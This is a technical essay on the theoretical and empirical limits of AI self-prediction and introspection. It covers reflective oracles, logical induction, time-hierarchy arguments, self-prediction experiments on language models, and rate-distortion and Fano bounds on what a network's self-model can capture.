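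Changing the sampling temperature moves the network between these cases. In this example, dividing the temperature by some number has the same effect as multiplying *k* by that number. If a network has *k* = 2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes it behave as if *k* were 8, so repeated correction would settle at temperature 1 but not at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the curve approaches the hard threshold.

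A language model usually states its forecasts in text, which weakens the case for a fixed point. If it must choose a whole percentage, it has only 101 possible forecasts. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to such a list, and the model could react to each forecast in a way that makes it false. Its reactions to "50%" and "51%" need not be similar, because different tokens start the computation from different vectors.

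The eight-unit network has the same problem in a simpler form, because the model unit M can only forecast that the working unit W will be on or off. Two model units could represent any one of four forecast probabilities, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If W turned on at random with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the forecast probability that it will be on, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. The forecast would still contain no information about the other working units, so a fixed point avoids the diagonal argument but not the counting argument.

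### Reflective oracles

The examples so far involve one system with a known reaction. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) ask whether a whole class of programs could predict one another and themselves. Simulation does not work here, because if two programs each simulate the other before acting, neither finishes.

They therefore give every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can answer even questions no ordinary program could. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

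This freedom lets the oracle handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer is wrong, as with any counterpredictive device. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then allow either answer. Only equal probabilities work. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, for example, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the rules would require the oracle to answer no every time.

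Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. They use an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's, allows a function to have a range of values at some points. This helps with the hard threshold. If the system may act with any probability when *p* is exactly 0.5, a vertical line closes the gap in the graph and crosses the diagonal there.

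The oracle also lets programs play games against each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other's definite choice, the loser would always gain by switching. With a reflective oracle, each program can find which choice has the higher expected payoff, given the other's probabilities. The only consistent result is that both choose heads half the time. In general, such programs play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

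These programs cannot predict with certainty what a particular program will do, since the oracle provides only probabilities. They are also not computable, because no ordinary program can do the oracle's job. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest result to computability, a proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that approach such an oracle's probabilities, but nobody can tell from the series how close the current estimate is. A network that had to act after some number of steps therefore could not determine whether its estimate was accurate.

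### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that works without an oracle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including some about its own probabilities, and revises them at each stage of the computation, called a "day".

The theory treats each probability as a market price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% corresponds to a price of 70 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can generate a trading strategy that makes unlimited profits from the algorithm's prices while risking only a limited amount of money. Errors that follow a simple pattern would let some strategy keep making money, so the prices cannot contain such errors forever.

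One consequence is the introspection theorem. It concerns a series of statements, one for each day, each paired with a claim that the algorithm's probability for that statement lies between certain bounds. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and the bounds are 0.5 and 0.7, the theorem guarantees that, in the long run, it gives the claim a probability close to 1. If its probability for the statement is clearly outside the bounds, it gives the claim a probability close to 0. The guarantee excludes probabilities very close to a bound, but this excluded margin shrinks towards zero over time.

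Paradoxes arise in the margin. Suppose each day's statement is "The algorithm will give this statement a probability below 80% today". Traders profit by buying shares in the statement when its probability is clearly below 80%, because it is then true, and by selling them when the probability is clearly above 80%, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to 80%.

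The algorithm does this without randomness. Each day its probability is a definite number, so the statement is either true or false, and someone with enough computing power could find out which. But the number is so close to 80% that no fast trading strategy can reliably exploit the difference. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox through real randomness, whereas a logical inductor avoids it because fast programs cannot predict whether the number will be above or below 80%.

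A logical inductor is computable, but its self-knowledge is approximate and comes only in the limit. The theorems guarantee nothing about any particular statement on any particular day, and the known bounds on how quickly the probabilities improve are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The theorems also depend on the algorithm revising its probabilities forever, which a language model with fixed weights does not do.

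### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work applies these ideas to agents that act on their self-predictions. It starts from AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. However, it treats itself as separate from its environment. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be one of the computable environments it considers.

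An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses can rely on its predictions only if the truth is among them. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The condition is hard to satisfy when the agent is part of what it predicts, because adding the agent to its own hypotheses changes its predictions, which changes the agent. So the set of hypotheses has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the agents that use it.

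Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set from programs with access to a reflective oracle. They apply it to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI proposed in 2023 that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. With the oracle, Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers possible, so its beliefs about itself can be consistent. The construction assumes that every agent uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues doubt this is realistic for separate agents, but find it sensible for an agent that predicts itself.

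*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between agent and environment. The agent considers whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything it observes. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can infer that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

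For these agents, Meulemans and colleagues propose a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single predictor, whose forecasts are a weighted average of the predictions of all programs in a certain class. Those programs can consult the oracle, so the predictor's forecasts depend on programs that use its forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent solution exists, but do not know whether it is the only one. They also prove that, in any universe that one of these programs generates, the predictor's forecasts almost certainly converge on the true probabilities.

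The new oracle has the advantage of leaving out the probability that a program never finishes, which a reflective oracle can assign to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. However, programs can consult the new oracle only a limited number of times for each bit they output. An agent can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and all agents must start with the same weights on the possible programs. Like a reflective oracle, the new oracle is an idealised device that no one could run as a network.

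Good self-prediction does not ensure good decisions. The existing argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as possible assumes that the agent's predictions about its own future remain sensible after it takes an action it would not normally take. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this assumption holds for any combination of strategies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for predictors that weight universes by their simplicity, and they avoid it by having the agent plan further ahead as time goes on.

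Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents, which also use one network to predict both actions and observations. But the convergence theorem does not apply to current agents, because it requires the oracle and a grain of truth, and ordinary training provides neither.

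## Can a network know its result before computing it?

Suppose someone wants to predict which of the four working units in the eight-unit network will be on after 100 steps. The model units could run an exact copy of the working units' computation, but every unit changes only once per step, so the copy would also take 100 steps and its answer, though correct, would come too late. An earlier answer requires a shortcut, a method that gives the same result in fewer steps.

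If a network's working units can form only 16 patterns and receive no outside input, they soon start repeating the same sequence. Anyone who watches them for 16 steps can then work out their pattern at step 100 without computing the steps in between. A larger network has far too many patterns for this method to help, and it may have no other shortcut.

### Lloyd's argument

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that no shortcut works for every system. He considers programs, called deciders, that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit. If a decider hasn't answered when time runs out, its answer counts as no. The proof adapts a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

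Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, and a forecasting program can work out, also within 1,000 steps, how any decider will answer any question. A question can be any text, including the text of a program. Someone could then write a contrary decider that does the following:

1. It receives the text of some decider *k*.
2. It uses the forecasting program to find out how *k* would answer if *k* received its own text.
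3. It gives the opposite answer.

If *f*(*d*, *k*) is the forecast of decider *d*'s answer to question *k*, the contrary decider's answer is *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*). When it receives its own text, it obtains the forecast of its own answer in time and does the opposite, so the forecast is wrong. No forecasting program can therefore be right about every decider and also keep to the deciders' time limit. (In the full proof, the limit grows with the length of the texts, because a program needs time to read them.)

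The contradiction disappears if the forecasting program is slower. If it needs 2,000 steps, the contrary decider runs out of time before it gets the forecast. The decider's answer then counts as no, and the forecasting program can correctly output that answer 1,000 steps later. Rice's theorem rules out a general forecasting program altogether. Here one exists, but it has to take longer than the decider in some cases. Lloyd notes that the contrary answers can be computed in a number of steps proportional to the square of the limit.

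### What the theorem implies for one system

The theorem states that every forecasting method within the limit fails for some decider. It does not state that some decider defeats every method, let alone that all deciders do. If a decider always answers yes, anyone can forecast its answers without running it. Lloyd accepts that some deciders are predictable and gives himself as an example. At one restaurant he always studied the menu for a long time, feeling that he might order anything, and then ordered the same dish, as his wife had known he would.

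For some individual systems, no shortcut predicts every answer. With enough extra time, a contrary decider could run each decider to the end of its time limit and then give the opposite answer. No program that keeps to the original limit can match all of the contrary decider's answers, because that program would be one of the deciders it contradicts. Any single answer is still easy to predict, because it is either yes or no, and a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gets it right immediately. This result, the time hierarchy theorem, limits only methods that must cover infinitely many questions, so, like Rice's theorem, it doesn't apply directly to a language model with a maximum text length.

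Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion about individuals: "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is right if simulating yourself means going through all the same steps and then reading off the result, but it does not follow for forecasts that use a shortcut. Lloyd's proof for deciders that answer questions about themselves again runs through the whole list of deciders, so it shows only that some of them need the extra time.

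Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that a general-purpose computer usually has to simulate other programs step by step to reproduce their outputs, however long that takes. They could not settle the conjecture. They point out that some programs are obviously inefficient, such as one that counts to a million before outputting yes, so a computer can skip most of their steps. They also note that a program many computers must simulate in full might be easy for others to predict. Whether a given network has a shortcut therefore depends on its details.

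### A fixed number of layers

A transformer can't add steps to a forward pass to predict its own output. In Olmo 3 32B, each pass goes through the 64 blocks once. Suppose the model has to name the second letter of the word it would produce for some prompt. If it repeated its entire computation for that prompt, it would use all 64 blocks and have none left to find the letter. A model with 65 blocks could run the 64-block computation and then find the letter, but it would have the same problem with its own 65-block computation.

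This rules out only an exact repetition of every block. If the word is already settled by block 50, the model has 14 blocks left to compute the second letter. A wide layer may also do the work of several narrow ones, so the number of layers alone does not determine how early the model can compute an answer.

### The cost of simulating another network

The number of weights can also be an obstacle. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, designed a transformer that runs a smaller transformer inside itself, and even trains it, during a single forward pass. They calculated how many weights this takes for inner models of different sizes:

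| Weights in the inner model | Weights needed to run it | Weights needed to run and train it |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 350 million | 1.2 billion | 3.4 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 2.7 billion | 7.4 billion | 21.8 billion |

To run the inner model, the outer model needs about three times as many weights as the inner one has. To train it as well, the outer model needs eight to ten times as many. Its vectors are also four times as long as the inner model's. Earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights to simulate much simpler models.

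The overhead is high because the outer model receives the inner model's weights as input, in extra vectors placed before the text. The weights are supplied this way because the outer model must be able to change them, and a network cannot change its own weights during a pass. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that if the inner model never changed, one could store its weights among the outer model's own and run it in the usual way. The threefold overhead therefore applies to a design that can run any inner model of a certain size, rather than to simulation in general.

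Logic circuits similarly need extra gates to be general. A circuit that can imitate any circuit of 1,000 gates has to receive a description of that circuit. Naming one gate out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so simply listing every gate's two inputs takes about 20,000 bits, about 20 times the number of gates. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that this overhead grows slowly. A circuit needs only some fixed multiple of *n* log *n* gates to imitate any circuit of *n* gates.

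A network can simulate itself without a second copy of its weights because it can use the ones it already has. If a prompt quotes a question and asks how the model would answer it, the layers can process the quoted question much as they would if it came alone. The model only needs enough layers left after it has found the answer to use it.

### More steps, or a shortcut

A language model can do a longer sequence of computations by writing more tokens, because each token goes through all the blocks in turn. Olmo has 64 blocks, so ten tokens allow a chain of computation up to 640 blocks long. A calculation too long for one pass can be spread over many if the model writes down intermediate results, as a person does in long multiplication.

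A model can predict its own output more easily by drafting it first, but this delays the prediction. For example, a model asked to name the main character of a story it would write can draft the story and then report the name. The forecast will be correct if the software is deterministic and the draft matches the story the model would write when asked directly. But if the story is 500 tokens long, the forecast takes 500 passes plus a few more, which is more computation than writing the story alone. The forecast can still be useful as a rehearsal when the real answer would have consequences.

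A forecast that takes less computation than the full answer has to leave something out. Krumm and Müller give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate from a few equations without following its molecules. Similarly, we can tell that the product of 48,271 and 9,356 is even without multiplying, because 9,356 is even. A model might likewise be able to use a request's topic to predict that it will refuse, without working out the wording of the refusal.

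A small property can still be hard to forecast. Lloyd's deciders answer only yes or no, and no general method can forecast even that one bit in time. A shortcut exists when the property depends on only part of the computation. Models that cannot write out their reasoning can therefore be expected to forecast the start of an answer better than a property that depends on the whole of a long one.

### Training a model to predict itself

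Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this kind of self-prediction. They quoted a prompt to a model and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without first writing any reasoning. They gave it the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They asked about properties because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt.

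Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on types of task not covered in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement alone does not show that the model used anything except the examples. As a control, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour:

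| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, by 17 and 13 percentage points. The advantage appeared in both directions, so it can't be explained by one model being more capable in general. More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point.

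In another experiment, the researchers changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about the model itself. Where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a fixed record of its earlier behaviour, its forecasts would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

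Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a prompt asks for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers might find the continuation, "Fuji", and the later layers extract the "u". The experiments tested only behaviour, so they do not show that this happens inside the network. The failures fit the idea, however, because a single pass has too few layers to write a story and then find its main character. When the property depended on a long answer, such as the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result.

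A lack of layers doesn't explain every failure. Binder and colleagues also trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, with 76.5%. Llama had enough layers to make fairly accurate forecasts, but it had no advantage over a model that had seen the same examples.

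### Is the advantage about the self?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea behind these experiments the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model interpreting itself can use information about its own computation that an outsider cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. However, the two models in a comparison differ in more ways than whose behaviour they are predicting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that differences in training data or learning tendencies could produce the same advantage. Lindsey describes another study in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, and the study found that it had no further advantage in predicting itself after accounting for similarity.

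This finding weakens the case for special access, but it is compatible with self-simulation. A model that forecasts by working out its own answer will also be good at forecasting any model that would answer the same way. Similarly, people can often guess what a close friend would order by considering what they would order themselves, without access to the friend's mind.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) looked for a self-prediction advantage in models without special training. Its test suite, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In one, a model must predict a particular word of its answer, such as the second, without reasoning first. The ten models in the main results scored between 38.2% and 60.4% on this task. It is unclear how far ahead the models had to predict, because the main text describes the task as covering the first ten words and the appendix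 only the first three.

In the other tasks, a model must forecast the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which of several similar prompts produced a text it had written, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task does little to distinguish them. Across the suite, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). This suggests that a model can have an advantage in predicting itself without special training, although the objection about similarity applies here too.

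The dilemmas give the most direct evidence on whether a network can forecast its result before computing it. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three models other than GPT-5.2 disagreed most. They then compared three sets of probabilities from GPT-5.2: its immediate answer, its forecast of what it would choose after reasoning, and its actual choice after reasoning. The forecast was much closer to the actual choice than the immediate answer was. GPT-5.2 therefore estimated in one short reply a result that normally takes a long chain of reasoning.

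This looks like a shortcut, but it doesn't necessarily rely on knowledge of GPT-5.2 in particular. Asking a model to forecast a considered choice may lead it to weigh the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the answers many models give after reasoning. A related experiment on Qwen3-32B supports this reading. When Qwen made a forecast, attention in one late layer was spread more evenly over the prompt than when it answered immediately. Transferring that attention pattern to the immediate answer reproduced about 24% of the difference between the two answers, even though attending more widely to the dilemma does not simulate the reasoning that would follow.

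Other tests of models without special training gave poorer results. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models which words they would list as associations, whether they would answer a request, and which of four questions they would find hardest. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored only 63% on associations. On question difficulty, larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%.

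Ezra and colleagues conclude that language models are fundamentally limited in representing their own behaviour because they cannot run themselves. However, four models that write out their reasoning averaged 68.3% on question difficulty, and four related models that do not averaged 68.7%. The reasoning models had room to attempt each question before ranking it, but did no better. The test therefore does not show that running out of steps caused the errors. The reasoning models may not have used their extra steps to attempt the questions.

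### One answer and a general tendency

Self-simulation can at best produce one answer to one prompt, but developers often want to know about broader tendencies, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such tendencies in nine sets of tests and asked models to predict their own rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship, was only 0.04 when models saw just a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

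Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training of Binder and colleagues on four newer models, and tested both abilities before and after:

| Model | Accuracy for a single prompt | Correlation for general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

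Every model became better at predicting its answer to a single prompt, but knowledge of general tendencies barely changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a hypothesis to explain this. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. No single forward pass contains the rate of a behavior across many situations. To find that rate by simulation, a model would have to work through many prompts and average the results, which takes many times the computation of one answer. Training can teach the model the rate as a separate fact, but that fact won't necessarily help with other situations.

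A researcher could test this hypothesis by training a linear probe to read the rates from a model's activations. If the probe failed, the information might be absent. If it succeeded, the model would be failing to report information that its activations contain, so the difficulty would not be a lack of computation.

### The output but not the process

Even perfect self-simulation would give a model its answer without an explanation of how it reached that answer. A person asked for the third letter of the capital of France thinks of "Paris" and replies "r" without learning how their memory found the word. In the Mount Fuji example, the later layers likewise need only the word "Fuji", not information about which earlier activations led to it.

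Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this distinction by setting two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and the system must represent something about those states, not just use them. They argue that a model simulating its own forward pass meets the first condition but not the second. They compare the second condition to a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values as an ordinary program does.

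The strong definition is open to dispute, but the difference between output and process matters under any definition. Suppose a model would choose option B in a multiple-choice test, either because it solved the problem or because the prompt contained a hint. Self-simulation forecasts "B" in both cases, so a correct forecast cannot show which explanation is true.

To predict whether a hint would change its answer, a model would have to simulate itself twice, once with the hint and once without. Binder and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage on this task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model to judge claims about its own behaviour in experiments that changed the prompt, and trained the other model on the same claims. Both became much more accurate, but the other model did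 as well as the one the claims described. The evidence on hints is mixed, however, since the paper also cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did find an advantage.

An outside experimenter can make the same comparison by running the model once with the hint and once without it. The model has to generate two full answers instead of one quick forecast, but this measures the hint's effect without relying on the model's ability to predict itself.

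## What must a self-model leave out, and how reliable can it be?

Most networks lack the space or time for a complete self-model, but neither limit determines what a partial one leaves out. In the eight-unit network, three model units can copy any three of the five working units. The counting argument applies equally to all ten choices, since each leaves out 2 bits.

The model units don't all have to be copies. Two of them could copy working units 1 and 2, while the third turns on whenever at least two of units 3, 4 and 5 are on. As before, assume that signals are instant and that each working unit is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others. An observer who guesses that units 3, 4 and 5 all match the majority is right about all three a quarter of the time and wrong about one of them otherwise, which makes 0.75 errors on average. With three copies, the observer has to guess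 the two uncopied units and makes one error on average. The majority unit therefore makes the model more accurate overall with the same number of bits, but the observer can no longer be certain about unit 3.

### Rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with such trade-offs. It requires a distortion measure, which assigns a cost to each difference between a state and its description. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, define the rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) as the lowest number of bits per state that can keep the average distortion at or below *D*. It is given by

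*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *X̂*),

where *X* is the state, *X̂* is its description, and the minimum is over all ways of describing *X* with an average distortion of at most *D*. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *X̂*) is the number of bits by which the description reduces uncertainty about the state.

If the distortion *D* is the proportion of units described wrongly, describing a unit that is on half the time takes 1 − *h*(*D*) bits, where *h*(*D*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *D*. Three bits for five units is 0.6 bits each, which gives a *D* of about 0.08, or an average of 0.4 wrong units out of five. Both self-models above do worse than this. A code can approach this limit by describing a long series of states together, but a self-model has to describe one moment at a time, so it may not be able to get its error that low.

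### Reverse water-filling

Activations usually have many possible values, so it matters how far off a description is as well as whether it is wrong. Suppose a state has four independent Gaussian components with variances (average squared distances from the mean) of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. If the self-model contains nothing, the best guess for each component is its mean, and the total squared error averages 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 21.25.

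Each bit spent on a Gaussian component can reduce its squared error to a quarter. With a budget of 3 bits, the first bit should go to the largest component, where it reduces the error from 16 to 4. Two components then have an error of 4, and the remaining bits reduce both to 1:

| Variance | Bits | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

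The total error is 3.25, or 15% of the original. Dividing the bits equally among the four components would leave an error of 7.5.

This method, called reverse water-filling, sets a water level *λ*, here 1. A component with variance *σ*² gets ½ log₂(*σ*²/*λ*) bits if *σ*² is above *λ*, and none if it is below. A larger budget lowers the level, so more components receive bits. If the components are correlated, the method applies to uncorrelated combinations of them. The optimal self-model therefore omits the smallest variations completely instead of describing everything a little less precisely.

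These figures are also limits for long series of states. According to Cover and Thomas, using one bit to describe a single Gaussian value by itself leaves 36% of the variance, rather than 25%.

### What the self-model is for

Squared error weights every component equally, but a small activation can matter more than a large one if it determines, say, whether a model refuses a request. Suppose a task weights squared errors in the smallest component by 64 and those in the largest by 1/64. The weighted variances are then 0.25, 4, 1 and 16, so the best allocation is 0, 1, 0 and 2 bits. The self-model now omits the component that varies most and gives the most bits to the one that varies least. Its unweighted error is 18.02 out of a total variance of 21.25. A researcher who judged it by how well it reconstructs the activations would rate it poorly, although no self-model of that size could serve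 the task better.

*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a similar rule, with weighted water levels, for signals valued for what they reveal about something hidden. *Task-Oriented Quantization for Quadratic Scheduling* (Armstrong, 2026) considers the extreme case in which some dimensions are irrelevant to the task and should get no bits. If a state has eight equally variable components but the task uses only four independent combinations of them, reducing the error to a quarter of the variance takes 4 bits instead of 8.

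Armstrong also shows that a description can be close to the right answer and still perform poorly. In his example, a scheduler must add one unit of electricity use across two time slots with existing loads of 0 and 10, while minimizing the sum of the squared total loads. The best schedule puts the whole unit in the empty slot. An even split is only 0.5 away from it in squared distance, but raises the sum by 9.5. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) avoids this problem by defining distortion as the loss in performance compared with the best decision. The same measure would suit a self-model that a network uses to make decisions, though training is not guaranteed to find the best allocation.

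### Forced and likely omissions

A self-model must sometimes leave out **its own latest update**, because it takes time to compute and so describes the state from before the computation finished. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a similar point about people in *Précis* (2005), writing that the experience of being present as a self is, strictly speaking, "just a form of memory". As with the delayed copies in the eight-unit network, the omission is forced only if something that the self-model does not determine, such as new input, changes the state before the computation finishes.

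*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) uses the regress argument to make a stronger claim, that a finite system cannot report on itself completely in real time and so must compress and select. But the argument fails if the report determines the rest of the state. The paper adds that a compressed self-account "distorts by construction", but an account can leave something out without distorting anything, as in the example of the three copied units.

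A self-model is likely to leave out fine detail. It must lose some information whenever the network's state has more entropy than the self-model can hold, but it loses small variations only if the distortion measure makes them unimportant. In the weighted example, it lost information about the largest component.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that no finite system can fully predict its own future, because it has distinct microscopic states that its self-model represents identically. For example, a computer chip treats a range of voltages as a 1, so a self-model made of activations doesn't contain the exact voltage. However, engineers design digital circuits so that such differences don't affect the computation. Leaving them out therefore need not make the network's activations harder to predict.

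A self-model is also likely to leave out **the steps that produced a result**. The majority unit, for example, does not record which of its inputs were on. Fields and colleagues describe a biological case in which the networks that control gene activity receive only a coarse summary of the cell's state, so they cannot distinguish changes that began inside the cell from those that began outside it. But a system with enough room can keep a record of its steps. A transformer's KV cache preserves keys and values from earlier computations, although a later layer may not use them to explain a result.

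**Whatever training never rewarded** is likely to be missing from a self-model, because including it uses capacity without improving performance on the training task. Such information may still survive as a by-product. For example, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence in Olmo's activations long before the model could report it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models described themselves very consistently, with reliability scores of 0.8 to 0.95, but the descriptions fitted other models about as well. Training that rewarded plausible descriptions of AI systems in general would likely produce this result, but the result does not prove that such training was the cause.

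### From missing bits to errors

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose someone uses *Y* to guess *X*, which has *N* possible values, and is wrong with probability *ε*. Then

*H*(*X*|*Y*) ≤ *h*(*ε*) + *ε* log₂(*N* − 1),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the number of bits still missing about *X* after reading *Y*. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that is possible with this error rate. It takes *h*(*ε*) bits on average to say whether the guess is wrong. If it is wrong, it takes at most log₂(*N* − 1) more bits to say which of the other values is correct. Since *h*(*ε*) is never more than 1, a weaker but simpler form is

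*ε* ≥ (*H*(*X*|*Y*) − 1)/log₂ *N*.

In the network with three copied units, 2 bits are missing and there are 32 reachable states, so any method of guessing the whole state from the model units is wrong at least (2 − 1)/5 = 20% of the time. The full inequality raises this bound to 24%. The actual error rate is 75%, because each reading of the model units fits four equally likely states.

The bound is low because it must hold however the missing 2 bits are spread over the 32 states. The full inequality gives a bound of exactly 75% when applied to only the four remaining candidates. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proves that the bound is exact when the candidates are equally likely, every answer has the same chance of being wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the alternatives.

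The number of missing bits doesn't determine the error rate. The earlier scheme that copied three units only when the first two were both on left out 3.6 bits instead of 2, but its error rate for naming the whole state was also 75%. Any three model units have only eight possible readings, and a guesser can be right about only one state per reading, so it will be wrong about at least 24 of the 32 states.

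### Reliability depends on the question

Few questions require the whole state. The next table gives the lowest possible error rates for two self-models on six questions about the working units. One self-model copies units 1, 2 and 3, while the other copies units 1 and 2 and records the majority value of units 3, 4 and 5.

| Question | Three copies | Two copies and a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is unit 1 on? | 0% | 0% |
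| Is unit 3 on? | 0% | 25% |
| Is unit 4 on? | 50% | 25% |
| Are most of the five units on? | 19% | 6% |
| Is an even number of units on? | 50% | 25% |
| What is the whole state? | 75% | 75% |

With three copies, an observer always answers the question about unit 1 correctly, but can do no better than a coin toss on whether an even number of units is on. Although both answers are a single bit, the parity question is harder because it depends on all five units, and one missing value leaves it completely open. Neither self-model is more reliable on every question, so it makes little sense to ask how reliable a system's self-knowledge is without specifying the question.

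*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models combining several facts. If a model's output carries less information about the answer than is needed to answer the question, some errors are unavoidable.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses the inequality in the other direction, to calculate from a model's error rate how much information its answers must contain. In 89.6% of trials, Olmo correctly identified which of nine sentences researchers had altered. If each sentence was equally likely to be the altered one, Olmo's answers contained at least 2.4 of the 3.2 bits needed to identify it every time.

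*Attention Deficits in Language Models* also concludes that a high error rate implies that the model used little information. This doesn't follow in general, because a yes-or-no answer that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. The model unit M, whose forecast always came out false, is an example. Blandfort and Pawar found a weaker version of this in language models. The models' self-assessments carried some information about their behaviour, but its direction differed from model to model. They conclude that the information was present but was garbled in the models' reports.

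### Reflection cannot restore what is missing

A network might try to improve its self-report by thinking about it for longer. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

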